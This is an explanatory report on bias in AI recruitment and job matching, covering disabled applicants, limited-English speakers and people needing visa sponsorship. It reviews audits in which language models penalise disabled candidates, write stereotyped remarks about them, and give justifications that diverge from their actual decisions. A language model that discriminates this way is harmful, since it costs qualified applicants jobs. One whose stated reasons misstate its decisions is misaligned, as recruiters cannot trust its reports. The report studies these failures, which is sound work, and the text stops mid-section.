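# Bias and inclusion in AI recruitment and job matching: disability, limited English and visa needs

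## How automated hiring and job matching work, and whom they may exclude

Automated hiring is the use of software to help choose employees. The software may show a vacancy only to certain people, sort applications, test and interview applicants, and rank them for a recruiter. Applicant tracking systems and job-matching platforms do most of this work. Employers use an applicant tracking system to collect, filter and rank applications. A job-matching platform, such as LinkedIn or Indeed, recommends jobs to people and people to employers. Either may use a language model, which is an AI system trained on text, to read, score and compare applications.

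Most research on bias in these systems concerns race and gender. Disabled people, people applying in a language other than their first, and people who need an employer's help to get permission to work face different kinds of obstacles. The evidence is substantial for disability, mixed for language and thin for visa status.

### How many employers use it

Estimates of employers' AI use vary widely depending on who answers the survey. In nationally representative US Census Bureau data analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Those figures cover everything from marketing to IT, so the share using AI in hiring is presumably lower, at least by firms' own understanding of what counts as AI.

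For *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed managers at 440 German establishments in 2025. A quarter used or were piloting AI in human resources, up from 18% a year earlier, and about 11% used it to pre-select applications. The sample leaves out establishments with fewer than 50 employees, so the national share is probably smaller. Some of the growth may also come from differences between the two years' samples, because use in human resources rose only from 16% to 17% among the 160 establishments that answered in both years.

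Surveys of people who work in recruitment give higher numbers. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites surveys by the Society for Human Resource Management, a US professional association, in which 43% of organizations used AI for some HR work in 2025, up from 26% in 2024. It also cites a 2021 survey by Fuller and colleagues of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Among those whose firm had a recruitment management system, more than 90% used it to filter or rank applicants. So filtering by software was routine before language models spread, and much of what follows does not strictly depend on AI. In the same survey, 88% of executives agreed that qualified candidates drop out because their résumés do not match the job description exactly.

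### One application from start to finish

Suppose a bookkeeper is looking for payroll work. She learned English as an adult, her work permit runs out next year, and she was out of work for eight months with an illness that still limits the use of her hands. Few employers would put her through every stage below. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, took evidence from over 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* (2026). These employers used automated tools mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career schemes. They had all volunteered to talk to a regulator, so their practice may be better than average.

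**Job recommendation.** The first filter operates before a job seeker applies. A recommendation system uses her profile, searches and clicks, along with the text of job adverts, to rank vacancies for her and candidates for recruiters. If a suitable job is far down her list, she will probably never see it, and nobody will record a rejection.

**Form and knockout questions.** The bookkeeper answers a fixed set of questions and either continues or is refused automatically. A question whose answer can trigger an automatic refusal is called a knockout question. Employers described these to the regulator as "kill questions", according to the ICO's *Key findings*. Applicants could answer only yes or no, and the topics included the legal right to work in the UK. The bookkeeper has that right today, but in eighteen months she will need visa sponsorship (an employer's support for a foreign worker's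 application for permission to work) to keep it, which a yes or no answer cannot show. The ICO does not count the result as a "decision" under data protection law, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate.

**Résumé parsing.** A parser converts a résumé file into a structured profile of employers, job titles, dates, qualifications and skills. Later stages often work from the profile, so a foreign diploma entered in the wrong field may be lost. The dates also reveal gaps in employment. If an applicant was out of work for eight months because of illness, the gap is a proxy for her illness, meaning a recorded fact that correlates with a trait missing from the system's data.

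Scoring systems compare a candidate's profile with the job description and produce a number or grade. An older method counts shared terms. *Better Together* (2025) describes a conventional pipeline in which recruiters shortlist candidates using their application materials and a "Resume Score", a keyword-based match between candidate and position. If a candidate writes "wage accounts" where the advert uses "payroll", this kind of score can fall even though her experience fits. A language model can identify the two terms as equivalent, but its scoring is harder to trace.

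**Tests** score applicants' skills or personality traits from their answers, game moves and sometimes response times. One company in the ICO findings receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places, and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment. A timed test with a mouse would measure the bookkeeper's hand speed as well as her accuracy. She might ask for a reasonable accommodation, which is a change to a test or process that gives a disabled person a fair chance without unduly burdening the employer.

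**Recorded or AI-led interview.** In a recorded interview, the candidate answers set questions on camera; in an AI-led one, software conducts the conversation. Automatic speech recognition software transcribes her speech, and the system usually also produces a score or written report. Researchers measure the transcript's accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If she says 50 words and the software gets four wrong, drops three and adds one, the rate is 8/50, or 16%. A scoring system that works from the transcript will treat those errors as hers.

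*Better Together* tests a version in which the AI interview takes place before a recruiter reviews the application. Such interviews were still uncommon in Germany in late 2025. In a survey that the staffing company Randstad (2025) published with the ifo Institute, an economic research organization, 6% of firms using AI in recruiting held interviews by chatbot, while 33% used AI to analyse résumés or questionnaires.

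The system combines each applicant's separate scores, using weights the recruiter has chosen for qualities such as adaptability. A dashboard then shows the applicants in ranked order or in red, amber and green bands.

**Human decision.** A manager receives the dashboard and, in principle, every file behind it, then invites or rejects candidates. In practice, managers may not review every file closely. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who was told in training to review all scores, but who concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' answers.

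Most applicants leave the process early, when they receive the least human attention. A typical job posting in the data behind *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) drew 233 applicants. Screening removed roughly 85% of them, leaving about 36, of whom about 7 got past the first interview and 2 received offers.

Different companies may build different parts of the chain. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that a parser may show no bias on its own but still contribute to discrimination once an employer connects it to a particular ranking algorithm and cutoff. In the bookkeeper's case, a parser that misreads one date could make her gap look longer, and another vendor's ranking tool could then lower her ranking because of it. Testing either product alone might miss this problem.

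### Rules, scores and rankings

The stages differ in what they produce, and that affects how a disadvantage turns into a rejection.

A rule rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer to one question, however strong the rest of the application and however few people applied. Rules are at least easy to inspect, because an employer can read the question and count the people it removed.

A score adds many facts together, so a strength can make up for a weakness. Losing five points for an employment gap may do no harm, or it may push an applicant below the cutoff, depending on where the employer sets it.

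An applicant's rank depends on who else applied. If 233 people compete for 36 interview places, the applicant ranked fifth can lose a few points and still get an interview, but the same loss would put the applicant ranked 36th below the cutoff. A small, consistent penalty against a group therefore does most of its harm near the cutoff, and does more harm as competition grows. Some systems rank applicants by sorting their scores. Others ask a language model which of two or more résumés is better, which introduces errors unrelated to the applicants.

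### What an audit of six decision formats found

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) measured how much the format changes the result when the evidence stays the same. They took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, in information technology, law, healthcare operations, medicine and education. For each job, they used a language model to write a baseline résumé containing only the required qualifications. They then made 14 variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. This gave them 210 résumés with a known order of merit. Fifteen experts from the relevant fields checked the order and agreed with it 81% of the time on average.

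Four language models judged the résumés: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The six formats were:

- shortlist or reject
- a grade from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist marking each qualification present, absent or unclear
- a choice between two résumés, with a tie allowed
- a ranking of four résumés

The 0–100 score reflected a change of three qualifications most reliably, followed by the five-point grade and then pass/fail. MiniMax-M3 gave the baseline résumé for a backend software engineer an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones. Yet on pass/fail, the model shortlisted every version every time. With the checklist, all four models reliably detected added qualifications, but the rate at which they detected a missing required one ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87%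 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The same score means different things in different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own pass/fail decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. A score of 65 therefore corresponds to a pass in two of the models and a rejection in the others. An employer that switches models but keeps its old cutoff may unintentionally change who gets through.

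The models were least consistent when comparing résumés directly. All four picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second: 58% more often for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% more often for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, those two models chose it less than half the time. In lists of four, the models picked the strongest candidate most often overall, but they were most likely to pick it when it came last and less likely the closer it was to the top.

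The only personal trait the audit tested was caste, as suggested by an applicant's surname. Surnames associated with disadvantaged castes made no statistically significant difference overall, though individual scores could differ widely. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gave scores of 55 and 78 to two résumés that differed only in surname. The audit therefore did not directly measure how these models treat disabled applicants, non-native speakers or people who need sponsorship, but its results show how studies of these groups could miss bias. A trait could lower an applicant's score by ten points without changing a pass/fail verdict, so a researcher who recorded only the verdict would report no bias. In a side-by-side comparison, the order of the résumés could completely hide the trait's effect unless the researcher shows every pair in both orders.

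### Three groups, and what equal treatment means for each

Such studies usually use paired tests, which compare outcomes for applications that are identical except for one trait. If the version that mentions the trait does worse, the trait is the cause. The method works well where fairness means treating similar applications the same way, but people with disabilities, limited English or visa needs also face other kinds of barriers.

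Disabled applicants often do not disclose their disability, but a system with no disability field can still pick up proxies for it. Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude from their review that withholding protected traits from the software is therefore not enough to protect disabled candidates. They also call disability bias underexamined. It has been studied less than race and gender bias, though more than bias related to limited English or visa needs. A disabled applicant may also need different treatment, such as more time or another format, so a test that is the same for everybody can shut them out. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a rule treats everyone alike but excludes one group more often. A study that compares paired résumés will not detect this kind of barrier, because it arises in the hiring test rather than the résumé.

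A non-native speaker's command of the application's language may be relevant to the work. A telephone adviser has to be understood, and a bookkeeper has to follow a query about a payslip but hardly needs to write an idiomatic cover letter. Whether a lower score is biased therefore depends on whether the software measured the language skills the job requires or only how closely the applicant sounds like a native speaker, and the score alone does not show which.

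Sponsorship is different because employers usually ask about it directly and may in many cases lawfully refuse it. A paired test that changed only this answer would very likely show a gap in outcomes, but the gap alone would not prove wrongdoing. It is worth checking the filter's accuracy, because it may reject people who need no sponsorship, or people the employer would have sponsored if someone had read their application.

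The groups also overlap, as they do in the bookkeeper's case. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which people with several marginalized identities fared worse than people with one. Studies that vary one trait at a time cannot detect this effect. Applicants cannot separate the causes either. If the bookkeeper is refused an hour after applying, she cannot tell whether the reason was her permit, her phrasing or her eight months of illness.

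## How language models rank résumés that mention a disability

Most evidence on how language models treat disabled applicants comes from experiments with altered or invented résumés. Three research teams asked models to choose between candidates, and each found a disadvantage for disability. A fourth studied what models write about disabled candidates. A résumé that mentioned autism lost every comparison in the earliest test, while disabled candidates in the largest and most recent test lost slightly more than half of their comparisons with equally qualified candidates. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers set up the choice.

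### GPT-4 and four extra honours

The earliest test began in 2023, when Kate Glazko, a doctoral student, noticed recruiters posting online that they used ChatGPT to summarise and rank résumés (University of Washington, 2024). In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) started with the real 49-item CV of a team member, a disabled graduate student in computer science. They made six longer versions by adding four items: a finalist's place for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a seat on a student panel and membership of a national student association. In each version, the four items referred either to one specific disability or to "disability" in general.

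GPT-4 then compared each longer version with the original for a real student research job at a large software company, ranking the two and listing the pros and cons of each. It did this ten times per version. The additions could only strengthen the CV, so the researchers reasoned that an unbiased system would always rank the longer version first. They later repeated the test with a customised GPT-4 given written instructions against disability bias.

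| Disability named in the added items | Times ranked first out of 10, GPT-4 | Times ranked first out of 10, GPT-4 with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 60 | 15 | 37 |

Two checks make it unlikely that GPT-4 ranked the CVs at random or penalised longer ones. It declared a tie seven times out of ten when comparing the original CV with an exact copy, but never when one version mentioned a disability. The researchers also tested a CV with the same four honours but no link to disability. GPT-4 ranked this longer CV first ten times out of ten when the honours had no theme, seven times when they referred to Seattle and six times when they referred to athletics, and some of the remaining runs were ties. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 before this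 second check, so its results are not fully comparable with the earlier ones.

The results for autism, deafness, depression and cerebral palsy differed from the comparison of identical CVs by more than chance would explain, but those for blindness and "disability" did not. All 60 runs used the same person and the same job, so they show how consistently GPT-4 marked down one CV and are much weaker evidence of how it would treat 60 different applicants.

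GPT-4's explanations contained recognisable stereotypes. GPT-4 described the autism version as having "less emphasis on leadership roles", though that version had one more leadership award than the original. It wrote that the candidate with depression focused on "personal challenges", which the CV did not mention, and that this might detract from the technical core of the job. It described the research in the cerebral palsy version as narrower, although the research was identical. Across all explanations, the word "research" appeared 664 times in connection with the original and 493 times in connection with the longer versions. "Commendable" appeared 30 times, always about a version that mentioned disability and usually just before a criticism.

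These explanations are weaker evidence of what caused the rankings than they seem, because a 2026 audit by Roy and colleagues found that language models' decisions often diverged from the justifications they gave. Glazko and colleagues also noted that GPT-4 never mentioned the cost of employing a disabled person, which employers often worry about.

### How far written instructions helped

The researchers built the customised version with OpenAI's no-code editor. They told the model to avoid ableist bias (prejudice against disabled people), apply principles of disability justice and show a commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. The longer CVs then came first in 37 of 60 comparisons, up from 15. A recruiter could write such instructions in an afternoon.

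The improvement was also uneven. Results for the CV mentioning depression did not improve, and the one mentioning autism still lost seven times out of ten. Only the gains for deafness and for "disability" in general were statistically significant. The final instructions also told the model to advocate for inclusive hiring, so some of the improvement may reflect a new preference for disabled candidates in addition to reduced bias. The experiment cannot separate the two, because it counts every win for the longer CV as correct. Glazko and colleagues warn against treating the customised version as an adequate fix.

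### Answering the disclosure question

Applicants can leave a disability award off a résumé, but many large employers also ask on their application forms whether the applicant has, or has ever had, a disability. This question, usually asked to monitor diversity, is harder to avoid. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested what happens if a language model is given the answer.

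Kamruzzaman and Kim made five small language models choose one of three job candidates with the same name, gender and race. They told the models that all three had similar qualifications, education and experience. One candidate had answered yes when asked about having a disability, one had answered no and one had not wanted to answer. The models made about 102,000 of these choices, for 16 occupations from categories that employ similar shares of disabled and non-disabled people. Kamruzzaman and Kim varied the wording of the request and shuffled the order of the candidates.

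In every occupation, all five models most often picked the candidate who answered no to the disability question. Llama 3.2 and Mistral more often chose the candidate who declined to answer than the one who disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. The bookkeeper from the previous section cannot truthfully answer no, and she cannot know whether "yes" or "I do not want to answer" would hurt her chances more, because that depends on which model the employer uses.

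Mistral generated one explanation in which the answer "no" suggested that the candidate "has built a career without needing accommodations" and would therefore be more adaptable. Other explanations contained the assumption that disabled people would struggle to adapt or do creative work.

This experiment is good evidence of the direction of the bias but poor evidence of its size. The models were given no résumés and could not declare a tie, and the candidates differed only in their disclosure answers, so even a slight preference can decide nearly every case. Employers collect these answers for statistics and can avoid the problem by withholding them from the screening model, which does not need them.

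### What models write about disabled candidates

*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) studied how models describe candidates rather than which ones they choose. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, were asked to write a conversation between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a schoolteacher or software developer. The 47 candidate profiles combined three disabilities (blindness, cerebral palsy and autism) with gender, American or Indian nationality, and high or low caste. One profile mentioned none of these traits. Each model wrote five conversations for each profile and job, for a total of 2,820.

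The researchers then looked for eight kinds of harm, including treating a candidate as less capable or independent, praising someone as inspiring merely for being disabled, and valuing a person mainly for improving the company's diversity. People labelled 165 of the conversations, and a version of GPT-5 that agreed well with their labels labelled the rest. At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% (26 of 60) of those about the candidate with no stated traits.

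The conversations varied with the candidate's disability. Those about blind candidates focused on screen readers and on whether the person could use the company's tools. Autistic candidates were described as having extraordinary focus and attention to detail, a flattering stereotype. Adding a marginalised gender or caste raised the scores for inspiration, exaggerated ability and tokenism by 10% to 51% on average, while adding a dominant one raised them by 6%. Four widely used commercial and open-source toxicity filters flagged none of this content.

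Phutane and colleagues did not measure whether the imaginary managers hired anyone, so the 99.7% figure is not a rejection rate. Their definition of harm is broad enough to include a remark that a candidate can be just as productive "with the right tools", which a manager might say while planning a reasonable accommodation. The prompt gave the models little beyond a candidate's identity, age and experience, so they were likely to discuss disability. The harm labels also appeared in 43.3% of conversations that didn't involve disability, so they must cover some ordinary talk about candidates.

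Still, the language could influence recruiters who read model-written summaries before they decide. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model's biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

### A test across 29 models and 177 occupations

The best estimate of the effect on selection comes from Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They covered 177 occupations that account for nearly half of US employment and generated 100 candidates for each, drawing education, experience, grades and skills from distributions based mostly on public data about the occupation. They then made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not disabled, and stated these traits in a short block near the top.

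Each model saw 400 pairs of résumés per occupation, or 70,800 in total, and had to answer "1" or "2". Unlike in a classic paired test, the two candidates always had different qualifications. The researchers therefore used a regression to separate the effect of disability from everything else. In simplified form, for candidates A and B:

log [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = β × (difference in disability) + δ × (difference in qualifications) + further terms for gender, race and order on the page

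Across the 20 fully trained models, the log discrimination ratio for disability (β) was −0.066. Zero would mean that disability makes no difference, and a negative value means that disabled candidates are at a disadvantage.

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of −0.066 gives 0.936, the ratio of the two selection rates. A disabled candidate is therefore chosen about 6% less often than an otherwise identical candidate without a disability. If the two were compared 1,000 times, the disabled candidate would be chosen about 484 times and the other about 516.

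In the same regression, a year of work experience had a coefficient of 0.522 and a year of education 0.122. Dividing the 0.066 disability penalty by each shows that a disabled candidate would need about six and a half weeks of extra experience, or about six and a half months of extra education, to make up for it. Almost any real difference between two candidates would outweigh the penalty, so it matters mainly when candidates near the cutoff are almost equal.

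The disability effect was also positive in some models and negative in others, which the average does not show. In contrast, every fully trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. An employer that wants to know whether its own system penalises disability has to test the model it uses rather than rely on the average.

Some disabled candidates fared worse than the average suggests. In occupations with the smallest share of disabled workers, the regression implies about 4% fewer selections, and in those with the largest share about 9% fewer. The penalty therefore weighs most on the jobs disabled people most often apply for. Candidates with no work experience at all also faced an additional penalty, which brings their total to about 11% fewer selections. Wang and colleagues compare this to employers who fall back on assumptions about a group when they know little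 about the individual. (Gaps within a work history are a separate signal, which this experiment did not test.)

Wang and colleagues found no significant extra penalty for being both disabled and female, or both disabled and Black. In the conversations in *ABLEIST*, however, models stereotyped disabled people more when they also had other marginalised identities. These findings are compatible, since a model can write more stereotyped text about someone without choosing them less often. *ABLEIST* also covered caste and transgender identity, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

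### What post-training changes

Developers build a language model in two main stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict text, using a huge collection of documents. Post-training, which Wang and colleagues call alignment, uses curated examples and human preferences to teach it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Some developers publish both the pre-trained and post-trained versions, so researchers can compare them.

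Wang and colleagues had ten such pairs, from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Before post-training the log ratio for disability was −0.0345, or about 3% fewer selections. Post-training added another −0.0526, bringing it to −0.087, or about 8% fewer. The change is 152% of the original penalty, hence the study's statement that alignment worsens it by 152%. (The result is higher than the 6% for all 20 finished models, so the ten unpaired ones, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, evidently had a smaller penalty on average.)

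The pre-trained models barely responded to qualifications and came close to choosing at random. Post-training increased the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%, more than it increased the disability penalty. The penalty therefore shrank relative to work experience, from the equivalent of about four and a half months to about two and a half. After post-training, a candidate with a disability is more likely to lose to an equally qualified candidate without one, but needs a smaller advantage in qualifications to make up for it.

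The same training stage increased the advantage of women by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%. Whatever developers do in post-training to counter prejudice seems to help those groups but not disabled people.

Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their sample whose data is fully open. Of the 110,295 examples they examined that were meant to teach safe behaviour, 4.6% mentioned disability, not far behind gender (5.8%) and race (5.1%). But examples about how a group is seen or treated were 22% less common for disability than for gender, and 33% less common than for race. Examples that argued for a group's equality were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race.

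The researchers also measured how changing a single label, such as "disabled", shifted the model's internal activity towards or away from choosing that candidate. At the final layer of the larger Olmo-3 model, post-training had raised this measure for women and Black candidates and slightly lowered it for disabled candidates.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. It rests on data from one model family, and only on the safety examples, which make up about 5% of the main post-training dataset. Wang and colleagues did not test it directly by retraining a model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty falls. They also suggest that a model may handle disability badly if it has learned only to ignore personal traits. Norms about race and gender mostly require that, but disability law sometimes requires employers to take a disability into account and adapt.

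### The larger penalty among human employers

Whether a 6% penalty is a reason not to use language models depends partly on how much human employers discriminate. Economists measure this with correspondence experiments, in which they send fictitious applications to real vacancies and count the positive replies. Wang and colleagues took their benchmark from *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, a meta-analysis by Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert of experiments published between 2005 and 2020. In those experiments, applicants who disclosed a disability received 41% fewer positive responses than those who did not.

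IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* breaks that average down into 46% fewer for physical disabilities and 38% fewer for mental ones. It also explains why these figures may be too high. Researchers try to choose jobs that the disability would not affect, but a vacancy notice may leave out a relevant duty, so some rejections could be legitimate.

For *The Disability Employment Puzzle*, Ameri, Schur and colleagues (2018) sent applications for 6,016 accounting jobs. A third of the cover letters mentioned a spinal cord injury, a third mentioned Asperger's syndrome and the rest mentioned no disability. The letters that disclosed a disability drew 26% fewer expressions of interest, about four times the average penalty among the language models.

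Ameri and colleagues found that the gap was concentrated among more experienced applicants and in private companies with fewer than 15 employees, which the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US disability discrimination law, does not cover. The more experienced disabled applicants were 34% less likely to get a response than their non-disabled counterparts, according to Rutgers University, where members of the team worked. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, candidates with no work experience faced an additional penalty. If models took over screening, the total disadvantage might fall but shift towards people looking for their first job.

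The comparison between 41% and 6% is rough. Employers in the field experiments could reply to every applicant or none, while the models had to choose one of two. The cover letters usually named a condition, but the résumés in the 2026 study said only that the candidate reported a disability. In the GPT-4 test, résumés that mentioned disability in general did better than those that mentioned autism or deafness, so 6% may understate the penalty for people who name a stigmatised condition. The gap is large enough that the human penalty is probably still larger, but these figures don't prove that a particular model is fairer than a particular recruiter.

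### Why the studies differ in size of effect

Forcing a model to choose between two résumés can turn a tiny preference into a large gap. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) showed this with signs of ethnic background in 620 otherwise matched résumés. When nine models had to pick one of two, the selection ratio was as low as 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. When the models scored each résumé separately, the scores of minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

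The same may not be true of disability, but all three selection tests in this section relied on comparisons. Kamruzzaman and Kim's test is the most likely to be affected, because their candidates were identical apart from the answer. GPT-4 did return ties in Glazko and colleagues' checks, so the lack of ties for disability is informative. In the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, the candidates differed in qualifications, so the models had something else to base their decisions on. This is probably one reason why the effect was so much smaller. These numbers may not apply to employers whose software scores each applicant separately.

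The signal of disability also differed. A leadership award and a seat on a panel suggest activism as well as disability, and GPT-4's negative comments about diversity work suggest that the activism at least partly influenced its rankings. IZA World of Labor raises the same doubt about experiments that signal sexual orientation through membership of a campaigning organisation. Comparison with the honours about Seattle and athletics cannot separate the effects of disability and activism, because neither honour involves advocacy. Honours for a women's engineering society, for example, would have been a closer comparison. A plain statement that the candidate has a disability avoids the problem but is less like what people put on a résumé.

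The models' age may matter too. Glazko and colleagues collected their main results from GPT-4 in the winter of 2023, while the 2026 study includes models up to GPT-5. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 models from three years of releases and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between generations. A similar shift could have reduced the disability penalty since GPT-4, but the existing studies cannot confirm this because their methods differ as well as their models. Rerunning the 2024 test on current models would be cheap and would help settle the question.

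### The limits of invented candidates

Invented candidates let researchers vary only disability, but this is also their main weakness. Glazko and colleagues acknowledge that many disabled people have had less access to education and work than other applicants. In the 2026 study, disabled and non-disabled candidates had the same distribution of qualifications. A model could treat those candidates equally and still reject most real disabled applicants by giving heavy weight to the years of experience they were denied.

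Real résumés are also more likely to contain indirect signs of disability than a label at the top, and a screening model may react more or less strongly to those signs than to a label. None of the four studies of language models followed real applicants through an employer's own system, with its instructions, cutoffs and human reviewers. The studies therefore cannot show how many disabled people have lost interviews because of a language model.

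They may also miss harm that builds up across employers. Wang and colleagues note that discrimination by human employers is concentrated in a minority of firms, so an applicant unfairly rejected by one firm may do better at the next. If many firms use the same model, a disabled applicant could face the same small penalty at each one.

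## Employment gaps and other indirect signs of disability or foreign background

A screening system can reject disabled or foreign-born applicants more often than others even if it has no data on disability or birthplace, because résumés contain facts that correlate with both. An employment gap, a run of short jobs or a line reading "medical leave" may result from illness. Foreign degrees, foreign employers and the languages an applicant lists can suggest where the applicant or their family came from.

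An employer may set a rule about one of these proxies, such as a maximum employment gap. A model trained on past hiring decisions may give the proxies weight because past hires had few gaps and mostly local degrees. A language model may also infer a disability or foreign background from the text and use it in its assessment. Applicants suing the software company Workday argue that its screening tools discriminate through proxies.

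### A six-month rule in numbers

In this invented example, 1,000 qualified people apply for payroll jobs, and 100 of them are disabled. Thirty percent of the disabled applicants have a gap of more than six months in their work history, compared with 10% of the others. The employer's software rejects everyone with such a gap.

| | Disabled applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 900 |
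| Rejected for a gap | 30 | 90 |
| Passed | 70 | 810 |
| Pass rate | 70% | 90% |

The ratio of the two pass rates is 70/90, or 0.78. Under a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of disparate impact.

Of the 120 people rejected, 90 are not disabled. A gap is therefore poor evidence that any one applicant has a disability, and a manager reading the rejected applications would see no pattern. Yet the rule rejects qualified disabled applicants three times as often as others.

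The result depends heavily on how common gaps are. If 20% of the disabled applicants had a gap, the ratio would be 80/90, or 0.89, and the rule would not be flagged, although it would still reject 20 qualified disabled people.

A paired test that varied only disability would miss this rule. If a researcher submitted two copies of the bookkeeper's résumé, one of which mentioned her disability, the software would reject both because both show the same eight-month gap, and the researcher would record equal treatment. To find the problem, the researcher would have to vary the gap itself or compare the pass rates of real disabled and non-disabled applicants.

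### How many employers filtered on gaps

The best-known figures on gap filters come from *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report by Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. Its three-country survey, mentioned earlier, questioned more than 2,250 executives in early 2020. For middle-skills jobs, which usually require some training but no four-year degree, 48% of employers filtered out candidates with a gap of more than six months. The software rejected them for the gap alone, so recruiters never saw their applications.

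This result comes only from employers whose recruitment software already ranked or filtered candidates, but people often quote it too broadly. In Harvard Gazette's *new study says hidden workers are being excluded* (2021), Fuller himself described it as "half the companies in the United States". About 63% of employers had recruitment software, and 94% of those used it to rank or filter candidates for middle-skills jobs. Multiplying these shares by the 48% that used gap filters (0.63 × 0.94 × 0.48) gives about 28% of all the employers surveyed. In the United States, where 75% had the software, the same calculation gives about a third, assuming that American employers used gap filters at the average rate.

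A date filter cannot distinguish between reasons for a gap. Fuller and colleagues list difficult pregnancies, physical and mental health needs, a relative's illness and a military spouse's new posting as reasons. They surveyed more than 8,000 "hidden workers", people who want a job or more hours but whom hiring processes tend to overlook. Three in ten said employment gaps stopped them from finding work or working more. Only years of experience was cited more often.

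The long-term unemployed in that survey had applied for an average of 44.2 jobs over five years and received 1.2 full-time offers, or about one offer for every 37 applications. Among all hidden workers who had applied for jobs, the rate was about one in 15. Gap filters may explain part of the difference, but people who have been out of work for years may also have older skills, poorer health or fewer jobs nearby.

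These surveys are from 2020, before language models spread through recruitment, and employers may have changed their settings since.

### How language models treat gaps

In an early test, *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) added signs of race, gender, pregnancy and political affiliation, as well as employment gaps for parental leave, to realistic résumés. They then asked GPT-3.5, Bard and Claude whether each résumé suited a job category. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, announced the work under the headline *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring*. Glazko and colleagues are more cautious, describing the pregnancy-related bias as limited.

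The models could answer only yes or no, and this format can hide a large difference in scores, as in the audit by Roy and colleagues. A small effect in this test is therefore weak evidence that the bias is small. The models are also long out of date.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, tested how ten newer models respond to statements about people with employment gaps. One statement was that people with a gap do their jobs just as well as people without one, and another was the opposite. The models chose from four answers ranging from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The researchers ran the test in 12 languages and with varied instructions, which produced 7,200 responses on this topic. They converted the answers to a scale from −2 (firmly against people with gaps) to +2 (firmly in their favour).

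On balance, all ten models favoured the view that people with employment gaps perform as well as others, with scores from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2. Two of the lower-scoring models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, slightly disagreed with that statement but disagreed more strongly with the opposite one.

This is encouraging, but a model's scores for particular résumés may differ from its general statements about gaps, just as its decisions can differ from its explanations. A favourable model also makes no difference if a six-month rule removes the application first. None of these experiments had current models score the same résumé with and without an eight-month gap, which would be a simple test to run.

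### Why deleting names is not enough

Some employers remove names, gender and nationality from résumés before screening to prevent discrimination, but the remaining details can point to the same traits.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested language models on anonymised résumés in Singapore. They turned 100 neutral résumés into 4,000 versions by changing the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. The models identified both traits with high accuracy and favoured the versions associated with Chinese and white men. The languages listed were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped reveal gender.

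An employer could respond by deleting the language field too. Chen and Xiao tested whether that would work, using the 620 résumés from their September 2026 study. They wrote 20 base résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. Every version listed English as the only language, and the versions of each résumé differed only in the prose of a final section called "Additional Information". In most versions, that section suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through an explicit reference, a community tie or a subtle hint.

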